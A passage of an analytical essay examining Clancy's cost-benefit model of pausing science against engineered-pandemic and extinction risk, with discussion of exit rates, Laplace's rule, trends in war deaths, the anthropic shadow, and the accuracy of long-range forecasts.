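| Break-even | 0.1545% | 0.1315% |

The returns in the two models differ almost fivefold, but the break-even values differ by only 15%. (An early passage of the report gives 0.12% for the second value.) The break-even value changes less because the assumptions affect both sides of the comparison. With constant growth, a year of science and a year's delay in the danger both save lives whose descendants multiply forever. The realistic model removes most of this effect from both sides.

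Clancy prefers the realistic model for estimating returns, partly because it agrees better with population forecasts. Under either model, the extra deaths would have to be three to four times what the experts forecast to outweigh the benefits of science, or 60 to 75 times what the superforecasters forecast. A break-even danger would be worse than repeating the Covid deaths of 2021 every year.

The start date makes little difference either. If the time of perils would begin next year without a pause, the break-even value in the first model falls from 0.1545% to 0.132%. But if it is already too late to delay the danger, a pause would only lose the benefits of science, so science is worth having at any level of risk.

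### How the exit rate affects the verdict

All these results depend on Clancy's assumption that the current epistemic regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, mainly because of transformative AI. He weights each future year by the chance that the regime will have lasted until then.

He assumes that welfare after the exit will be the same whether or not science paused, so it cancels when he subtracts one scenario from the other. He therefore doesn't have to describe the new regime.

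The weight after 20 years is 67% at an exit rate of 2%, but only 12% at 10%. The effect is far larger for benefits that take 74 years to arrive. The last two columns of this table show the results of Clancy's model with constant population growth and higher exit rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly chance of exit | Weight after 20 years | Weight after 74 years | Return on science with no danger | Break-even extra mortality |
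|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 22% | 331 | 0.15% |
| 5% | 36% | 2% | 4 | 0.014% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.04% | 0.02 | 0.0004% |

The danger starts in year 15, long before the benefits do, so a higher exit rate removes much more of the benefits than of the harm and lowers the break-even value. At 5%, the experts' mortality figure is enough to make a pause worthwhile, and at 10% even the superforecasters' figure is enough. Clancy correctly calls his 2% rate conservative because it is less favourable to science than the rates he inferred from the tournament. But 5% would be more conservative still, and it would reverse the verdict for anyone who trusts the experts.

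Some people hold views that imply such rates. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6.7% a year. Someone with this view should give benefits 74 years away a weight of about 0.6%. At these exit rates, nearly all the benefits and much of the harm disappear from the calculation. The main conclusion is then that a year of ordinary science makes little difference either way, not that science is dangerous.

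The table also exaggerates the fall, because Clancy treats all the benefits as arriving in year 74, the average for the whole world. He estimates that people in rich countries start to benefit after about 20 years. Ignoring this earlier start matters little at 2%, but at 10% the early benefits would be most of the total, and including them would raise the break-even value.

When the exit rate is below about 0.6% a year, the population in the first model grows faster than the weights shrink, so total future welfare becomes infinite. The superforecasters' implied rate of 0.05% is in that range.

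### Adding extinction

So far, the model treats extinction as a pandemic with a 100% death rate. But if everyone dies, humanity also loses whatever would have come after the current regime. That part of the future no longer cancels out, because an extra year in the time of perils slightly lowers the chance that anyone reaches it.

The tournament's superforecasters and experts disagree most about extinction risk. Clancy infers a yearly risk during the time of perils of 0.00016% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.02286%, or 143 times as much, from the experts'.

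He does not try to estimate what the future beyond the regime is worth. He solves for the value at which a pause becomes worthwhile, in years of today's world welfare, meaning the welfare of eight billion people living as they do now. In outline, the calculation is

break-even value of the future ≈ gain from a year of science ÷ yearly extinction risk

In the realistic health model with the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of today's world welfare, or 11 days. Dividing that by 0.00016% gives a break-even value of about 19,000 years. With the experts' figures, a year of science is worth about 8 days and the break-even value is only 95 years.

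| Forecasts | Constant population growth | Realistic health |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| Experts | 472 years | 95 years |

The pause is better if the future is worth more than the value in the table, which is measured in years at today's population and welfare. On Clancy's scale, people ten times as rich as today have about 2.2 times as much welfare, so 9,000 years at that income would be worth about 19,000 of ours. If there were also ten times as many people, about 900 years would be worth the same amount.

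Readers can check these thresholds against their other beliefs. If the risk of extinction after the current regime is constant and each century is as good as the present, the future is worth 9,900 years at a risk of 1% a century and 99,900 years at 0.1%. A reader who trusts the superforecasters should want science to continue in the first case and prefer the pause in the second. For a reader who trusts the experts and the realistic health model, even a 50% risk in every later century leaves a future worth 100 years, just enough to favour the pause.

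Clancy shows that if income grows by 1% a year and population is constant, a future worth 19,000 years corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.05% a year, and one worth 95 years to about 1.4%. US government guidance from 2023 used 1.1% for the most distant effects. Someone who used that rate with the realistic health model would also pause science if they accepted the experts' forecasts, but continue it if they accepted the superforecasters'.

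If the future is long enough, no plausible forecast of the risk is low enough for the benefits of science to outweigh it. Clancy points out that a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy, with a billion times today's population for billions of years, is worth at least a million years of today's welfare. A million years is ten times the highest threshold in the table.

The extinction forecasts may not be very stable. The superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 0.1% before the tournament and 0.01% after it. With the earlier figure, their threshold in the realistic health model would be about 1,900 years instead of 19,000. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to a survey in which members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages.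 An institute employee replied that the effect had surprised the team. He thought it was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, but said researchers had hardly studied forecasts of very low probabilities.

### Whether faster science could lower the risk

The extinction calculation assumes that a year of science only brings the danger closer. Science might also make the danger smaller or shorter, for example through better vaccines or lighting that disinfects the air. Clancy calculated that a year of better science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to make up for the extra year of danger. This is because, at an exit rate of 2%, the current regime lasts about 50 years on average, so an extra year adds about a fiftieth to the total danger. As a rough guide to what is feasible, he used the rate at which science reduces deaths from ordinary causes, which is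 about 0.26% a year, far below the 2% needed.

This benchmark may be too pessimistic in an emergency. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers were about Covid-19, up from almost none. The experts in the tournament also expected the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, from 0.41% to 0.13% in a world that otherwise stays like ours. If science causes that fall, faster science would make the dangerous period start and end sooner and could shorten it, much as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about state risk. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that AIDS research was a reason for pessimism, because it got a lot of money quickly but took a long time to produce good treatments.

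He did not build a model of how much faster science might shorten the danger. He gave his own probabilities instead:

- a 25% chance that the experts are right about the level of risk
- a 50% chance, if so, that the danger still depends on discoveries that scientists have yet to make
- a 50% chance that faster science would not get humanity to safety sooner

Multiplying these gives the roughly 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. The figure depends heavily on three judgements that cannot be derived from his equations. Raising them to 50%, 70% and 70% would give about 25%.

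Even a 6% probability could be enough to favour a pause. If the experts' extinction risk applies with that probability and science otherwise has no effect on extinction, the pause is better in the realistic health model when the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of today's welfare. But Clancy's figures also give a 6% chance that the experts are right, the danger is still avoidable and faster science helps humanity escape it. If science would reduce the risk in that case by as much as it raises it in the first case, the two effects cancel and only the ordinary benefits of science are left.

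## What a past without catastrophe can and cannot show

The superforecasters and experts in Clancy's study disagreed widely about extinction, but the historical record also provides some evidence. No technology has wiped out humanity, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This record limits how high the hazard rate can have been, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate the limit.

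### Two rules for an uneventful record

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the probability of an event that has not happened in n tries. His rule of succession gives 1/(n + 2) for the next try.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that every yearly hazard rate h from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A rate of h produces n safe years in a row with probability (1 − h)^n, so after n safe years she weights each rate by that probability. High rates lose almost all their weight. The weighted average is

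∫ h(1 − h)^n dh / ∫ (1 − h)^n dh = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. In effect, she has added two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. For the 81 years since 1945, the rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the yearly probability of catastrophe, h, instead of an estimate. Statisticians often reject a value of h if it would produce n years without a catastrophe less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − h)^n equal to 0.05 gives h ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 81 years, the limit is about 3.7% a year.

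Many rates below that limit are still alarming. If the true rate were 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be 44%, so the record would be unsurprising. But the chance of nuclear war over the next century would be 63%.

Laplace's 1.2% also depends on what the person believed before she saw the record. If her earlier beliefs were equivalent to seeing one event in 10,000 imaginary years, 81 safe years would only lower her estimate from 0.01% to 0.0099%. The starting date matters too. If she includes 1945, the record has one event in 82 years, and the rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%. That year can arguably be left out because only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate, but leaving it out halves the estimate.

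### Rates too small for the record to separate

The extinction risks Clancy inferred from the two groups' forecasts are both far below 1% a year. Suppose the world had lived with engineered viruses for as long as it has with nuclear weapons.

| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of 81 safe years |
|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.02286% (experts) | 98.2% |
| 0.00016% (superforecasters) | over 99.9% |

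Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right would, after seeing the record, give the superforecasters a 50.5% chance. The record would have to include about 13,000 years without a catastrophe to be 20 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'. Yet whether Clancy's analysis favors a pause in science depends heavily on which rate is right.

The actual record is much weaker than this imaginary one. Clancy assumes that nobody can yet engineer a virus capable of causing extinction, so there are no years of exposure to the danger to observe. With n at zero, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, which is just its starting assumption, and the rule of three gives no upper limit.

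### Whether the coming years resemble the past ones

Both rules treat past and future years as draws from a process that doesn't change, which statisticians call stationary. Nuclear danger probably isn't stationary. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and governments have added both faster missiles and crisis hotlines.

A long record without catastrophe does not rule out a recent rise in danger. If the hazard rate was 0.1% a year for 71 years and 2% a year for the last ten, the chance of 81 safe years is 76%. At a constant 1% a year, the chance is 44%, even though the current danger is half as great. The rule of three puts an upper bound only on the average rate over the period, so the current rate could be higher.

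An average annual risk can also hide one very dangerous year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If every other year since 1945 had carried no risk, 1962 alone would still bring the average to between 0.4% and 0.6% a year. Nobody can check Kennedy's estimate, but a count of years without nuclear war treats 1962 like any quiet year of the 1990s, so anyone who thinks he was even roughly right has evidence that the count leaves out.

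### Humanity's age and natural extinction

For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, the record is thousands of times longer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which makes the probability of surviving t years

e^(−μt)

They then looked for rates that would make humanity's survival so far very unlikely. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, a species has a 10% chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 14,000, it has a one in a million chance. The team therefore concluded that the natural rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. (The rule of three, with its 5% standard, would give about 1 in 67,000.)

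Older starting points give tighter limits, if earlier humans faced similar risks.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Limit at 10% likelihood | Limit at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

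The method covers undiscovered natural dangers, because they would also have had 200,000 years to strike. It gives only an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower.

Other species provide a check on the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. One high estimate of the extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per species each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, which would break the limit if each one threatened extinction. But humans survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and most other great apes show no obvious collapse in numbers from that period.

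These limits don't apply to new technology, because earlier humans did not face it. The reasoning works only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined. People lived for 200,000 years without gene synthesis, so their survival is no evidence of how safely we will live with it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also apply their limits to natural dangers that modern conditions may have worsened. Anyone who claims that a naturally occurring disease now has a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 of wiping out humanity must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times under their tightest limit.

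The natural record can put an upper limit on the risk from a technology if similar events have already happened many times in nature. Physicists have considered whether a collision in a particle accelerator could start a reaction that destroys the Earth. Cosmic rays constantly produce similar collisions. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* puts the natural rate of such disasters below one per billion years. It also cites a safety report's estimate that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Together, these figures put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion per year. No comparable argument applies to engineered viruses, because the worry is that a designer could combine features that evolution has not.

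### Whether war has really declined

Researchers have more evidence about war than about extinction, because wars have happened many times and seem to have become less frequent. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence, including war, have declined over the centuries. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he credits the modern state, commerce and cosmopolitanism, among other things. Historians call the decades since 1945 the "long peace" because there has been no war on the scale of the world wars since then.

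It is mathematically difficult to extrapolate from past wars because a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They found that the distribution of deaths had a very fat tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. They estimated that wars ten times as deadly are only about 4.6 times as rare. A thousand months without a world war are therefore a much poorer guide to the worst war to come than the heights of a thousand randomly chosen adults are to the tallest height in the next thousand, because human heights don't have a fat tail.

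Cirillo and Taleb found that wars that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, though the gaps varied widely. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, 52% of the gaps would last sixty years or more. They also estimated that the true average death toll of large wars, adjusted for changes in world population, is about twice the average in the record. A record of this length usually contains too few of the very worst wars, so it makes war look less deadly than it is.

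They concluded that the data supported neither a change in violence nor its absence. Cirillo went further in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, writing that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. That goes too far, because the chance of a sixty-year gap would be 72% if the rate of these wars had halved, compared with 52% if it had not changed. The gap is therefore weak evidence for a decline, and someone with other reasons to expect one should become slightly more confident.

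### How much longer the peace would have to last

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked how many more peaceful years it would take to confirm a change in the rate of large wars. His data covered 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, meaning at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began by 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, and only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

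To find out whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated histories in which nothing changes:

1. Keep the year in which each of the 95 wars began.
2. Give each war a death toll drawn at random from the 95 real ones.
3. Count the large wars and look for long quiet periods.
4. Repeat many times.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports that 62% of these simulated histories contained a period at least as peaceful as the one since 1940. Clauset then extended the simulations into the future and found that the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become too unlikely under the unchanging model. Even if no large war happened anywhere after 2003, the peace would reach that point only a few decades sooner.

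The 62% is how often a quiet period of that length appears *somewhere* in the 181 years. Someone might object that 1945 was not arbitrary, because nuclear weapons and the United Nations both arrived then. If she fixes the period from 1940 in advance and takes the earlier rate of one large war every 6.2 years, she should expect about ten large wars in 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer is only about 5%. But the earlier rate includes both world wars, and at the average rate for the whole 181 years, the chance is about 15%. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether people had a good reason to choose the date before they looked at the numbers.

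Clauset writes that his result doesn't rule out a moderate change, and that the small number of large wars in his data makes any change hard to detect. A test that needs another century to confirm a halving in the rate of large wars would often miss a real improvement. He told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might confirm a change sooner.

### Later evidence for a change

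Other statisticians have since used change-point methods, which search a series for the date that best divides it into two parts with different behaviour. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied one to the same 95 wars. They modelled death tolls of all sizes instead of only counting the large wars, and found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950. Nygård told Science Norway that the wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as the wars before it. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the date of the change could also be 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War.

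Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for more than one change. They first tested the available methods on simulated data with 600 wars and a single change in the middle, and most failed to find exactly one. With the method they judged best, they found changes in the real data around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994. When a series has changed several times, we have less reason to expect its latest state to last.

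The answer also depends on what researchers measure. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) analyzed 570 conflicts from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. Using raw death tolls, he estimated the probability of a decline to be at most 37% for any date after the Second World War. When he divided the deaths by world population, the probability passed 66%, with 1947 as the most likely turning point.

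Dividing war deaths by population is reasonable for estimating an individual's risk of dying in a war, which is the risk that interests Pinker. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that even wars of constant size would seem to shrink. The adjustment also assumes that doubling Canada's population should increase the deaths in a war in Yemen. Both measures describe the past correctly, but only the unadjusted death tolls can show whether whatever causes wars has become less violent in absolute terms.

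Even a real decline in the deadliness of typical wars may do little to reduce the risk of extremely deadly ones. If every war became a quarter as deadly and the tail of the distribution kept the shape that Clauset estimated, the chance that a given war would exceed some very high death toll would fall only by about half. Clauset's unchanging model gives a 43% chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War within a century, which would fall to roughly 24%.

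One reason for the fat tail is that small wars can grow. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how yearly battle deaths changed within conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. If so, the post-war record is peaceful partly because some wars, such as the Korean War, stopped growing when they did. Death tolls alone can't show whether leaders deserve credit for that or were lucky.

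*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) supplements data on battle deaths with the frequency of relevant words in books, an idea that came from Pinker. This can narrow down the date of a change, but only if the writing and the wars changed at the same moment, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

### Why nobody observes a past in which everyone died

Every surviving civilisation finds that it has never gone extinct, however dangerous its world has been, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), named for the part of possible history that no one could observe, argues that people therefore underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

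Imagine 2,000 inhabited planets. Half are in a dangerous region, where each has a 50% chance of a giant impact, and half are in a safer region, where the chance is 10%. An impact kills everyone nine times out of ten.

| | Dangerous region | Safer region |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No impact | 500 | 900 |
| Impact with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Impact with no survivors | 450 | 90 |
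| Planets that still have astronomers | 550 | 910 |

In the dangerous region, 50 of the 550 surviving planets have had an impact. If the astronomers there pooled their records, they would estimate the chance of an impact at 9%, when it was 50%.

Suppose an astronomer finds no impact in her planet's past and doesn't know which region she is in. She might reason that she could only have found herself on a surviving planet. Among surviving planets, the chance of a past without impacts is 91% in the dangerous region and 99% in the safer one. Because these chances are so close, her probability of being in the safer region rises only from 50% to 52%.

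Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the shadow biases estimates of catastrophic risk from the historical record. The planet example shows how that could be right. Of the 1,400 planets with a clean record, 900 are in the safer region, so the astronomer should put her probability of being there at 64%. Her earlier reasoning ignored that planets in the safer region are more likely to have astronomers at all. Once she includes this, a clean record is 1.8 times as likely in the safer region, as it would be for an outside observer who could see every planet.

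The pooled 9% is still wrong as an estimate of how often impacts happen in the dangerous region, so the astronomers need to correct for the missing planets when they count past disasters. Even so, survival is some evidence of safety.

A defender of the anthropic shadow could argue that we have only one Earth, with no other planets to count, and should ask only what an observer would see given that she exists. This is hard to accept for the recent past. A child alive in 1945 could have decided that if humanity was still here in 2026, she would think a high yearly risk of extinction less likely. It would be odd for her to discard that evidence in 2026 because she would not have been around to see the alternative.

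Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much selection could distort their upper limits on the natural extinction rate. They assumed that early humans had to take some further step, such as inventing writing or science, before anyone could study the record. If this step happens by chance at a constant rate, selection raises their limits by less than a factor of two, however low that rate is. Suppose species usually die out within 1,000 years and usually need a million years to develop science. The few that develop it must do so quickly, so their scientists will find a history of about 1,000 years. A history of 200,000 years would therefore still be strong evidence against such a high rate of extinction.

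The limits fail only if science was very unlikely to develop early. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every scientist would look back on a history at least that long, however great the danger had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, partly because people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

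Selection matters even less for the nuclear record, because most uses of a nuclear weapon would leave billions of people alive to notice. The 81 years without such a use are therefore close to a fair sample.

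## Weighing a good historical trend against a forecast of danger

Nobody has yet lived alongside viruses engineered to cause extinction, so an uneventful past is little help in judging how dangerous they would be. We have far more evidence that science makes people richer and healthier. Clancy thinks this trend very likely outweighs sensible forecasts of the danger. To assess his claim, we need a way to weigh a good record against a warning that conditions are changing.

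### Failed alarms and heeded warnings

People who trust the trend can point to many alarms that failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer. Long-range forecasts are also generally hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many old forecasts were too vague to score or depended on information that is now hard to find. A follow-up study that Open Philanthropy commissioned had similar problems.

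People who trust the forecast can reply that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. The doomsday equation was based on two thousand years of population data, and it failed after prosperity stopped leading to larger families. They can add that a warning looks like a false alarm if people act on it in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst damage never happened.

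Suppose experts have raised 20 alarms. There was no danger in 14 cases, people prevented the disaster in five, and in one they ignored the warning and the disaster happened. A historian who counts only the disasters will conclude that alarms are right one time in 20, but the danger was real in six cases. To correct the count, she has to judge what would have happened without the warning, and often nobody knows. For example, companies spent heavily on fixing computer date errors before the year 2000, and people still disagree about how much of that work was necessary.

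Projecting the benefits of science forward is also extrapolation. Clancy assumes that another year of science will add about as much to incomes as it did in the past. His break-even value, the extra yearly mortality that would cancel those benefits, is roughly proportional to them. If a year of science now brought only a quarter of the benefits he assumes, the break-even value would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. That is slightly below the 0.0385% he inferred from the experts' forecasts, so the benefits would no longer outweigh the danger for someone who trusts the experts.

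### Combining the old hazard rate with a new one

Someone who is unsure whether conditions have changed can combine both possibilities in one estimate. Let h_old be the yearly hazard rate if conditions are the same as before, h_new the rate if they have changed, and q her credence (the probability she assigns) that they have changed. Then

h = (1 − q) × h_old + q × h_new

Suppose the old rate is one in a million a year and the new rate is one in a thousand.

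| Credence that conditions have changed (q) | Overall yearly risk | Share of the risk from the new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91% |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 99% |

The new conditions account for most of the risk once q/(1 − q) is greater than h_old/h_new. In this example, a credence of 0.1% is enough.

A longer safe record under the old conditions lowers only h_old. Even if the old rate were known to be zero, someone who puts q at 1% would lower her overall estimate only from 1 in 91,000 to 1 in 100,000. The record of false alarms is more relevant because it is evidence about q. If 50 similar alarms had all been false, Laplace's rule would give a 1 in 52 chance that the next one is true. It would take about 1,000 false alarms in a row to bring q down to 0.1%.

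One worry about this formula is that anyone can get a frightening answer by imagining a large enough disaster. In a version of this problem that philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward, so that even a minute chance he is honest seems to justify paying. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on responding to warnings of disaster, replies that the objection isn't really relevant to AI, because the probabilities claimed there are far from tiny. But the probability someone claims is different from how much credence we should give the claim. A stranger might say he is 90% sure of a disaster and still give us no reason to raise q above one in a billion. The reply works only if there are reasons to take the people raising the alarm seriously.

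Clancy favours the superforecasters' estimate of yearly extinction risk (0.00016%) over the experts' (0.02286%) by three to one. Averaging the two estimates with those weights gives about 0.0058% a year, which is 36 times the superforecasters' figure, and 98% of it comes from the experts' estimate. Even someone who is 99% sure the superforecasters are right should more than double their figure. Clancy writes that extinction is too remote to drive decisions if the superforecasters are right. That may be true, but favouring them by three to one only reduces the experts' estimate by about three-quarters.

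Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, that averages mislead when the estimates behind them differ by several orders of magnitude. On Bates's figures, we probably live in a world where the risk of an AI catastrophe is below 3%, even though a few much higher possibilities raise the average. This fairly describes where most of the probability lies, but someone deciding whether to take a risk needs the average. If a coin toss decides whether a bridge has a 0% or a 20% chance of collapsing under her, her chance of falling is 10%.

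### When the calculation may be wrong

The same reasoning applies to a single estimate if it is very small. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

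If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Clancy's report contains an error of this kind. One sentence gives the experts' yearly extinction risk as 0.00385%, but the table below it gives 0.02286%. The result hardly depends on this figure,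 so the error makes no difference there.

An argument can fail because its calculations are wrong, its model leaves out something important, or the theory behind the model is false, and a margin of error usually doesn't account for any of these.

If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument raises the overall probability, because almost any other value is higher. For a middling probability such as 10%, mistakes might just as easily make the estimate too high as too low, and correcting for them makes little difference.

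A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If two arguments each put the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the same chance of catastrophe if both fail, the overall probability is about two in a billion.

Particle colliders are an extreme case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the safety argument is flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability is then about one in a billion, and it would be practically the same if the calculation had given 10^−20. Physicists can therefore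 reduce the estimate much more by finding an independent safety argument than by refining the calculation.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Forecasts of engineered pandemics rely on people's judgement, so it matters whether anyone can forecast decades ahead. Some of the best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in 1988 and 1997 asked specialists and other professionals which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and which borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers once the 25 years were up, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

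Experts on nuclear proliferation did better than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). On average, the experts put the chance that North Korea would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years at 72%, and the non-experts put it at 52%. For Taiwan, which did not acquire them, the experts said 1% and the non-experts 7%.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, uses another measure, which is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. The proliferation experts scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25 years, while the non-experts fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, experts had no clear advantage, and scores fell from about 86% at five years to 75% at 25.

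Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from their study. It included only four proliferation experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and the team chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero, so 65% of the answers were zero. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether people can tell a 0.01% risk from a 1% risk, which is what matters for extinction.

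In 1997 the team also asked about nuclear war. The proliferation experts gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. A single use between 2007 and 2022 would have given the experts the worse score, 0.40 against 0.37. For the full century to 2097 the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group is more skilled would not help with that estimate.

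The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested in response that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are fairly regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. Building a nuclear weapon takes identifiable materials, skills and political motives, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Engineered pandemics seem to have features of both, because specialists understand the technical steps of making a virus well, but whether a small group will decide to release one is much less regular. The study therefore gives reason not to assume that generalists will forecast biological risks better than experts, but only weak reason to expect experts to do better.

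### The first scores from the 2022 tournament

There is now some direct evidence about the forecasters Clancy relied on. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported their scores on the 38 short-term questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament whose answers had become known. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI.

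Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

They made large mistakes about AI, and the superforecasters' were worse. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened.

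| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

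These scores also give some support to trusting trends. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but even it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which makes simple rules look good. Such rules would also have done well on nuclear war since 1945, but they cannot predict a break in the trend.

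The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate participants did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

### Clancy's reasons for preferring the superforecasters

Clancy wrote his report before these scores came out. He gave three reasons for thinking that the superforecasters were more likely to be right.

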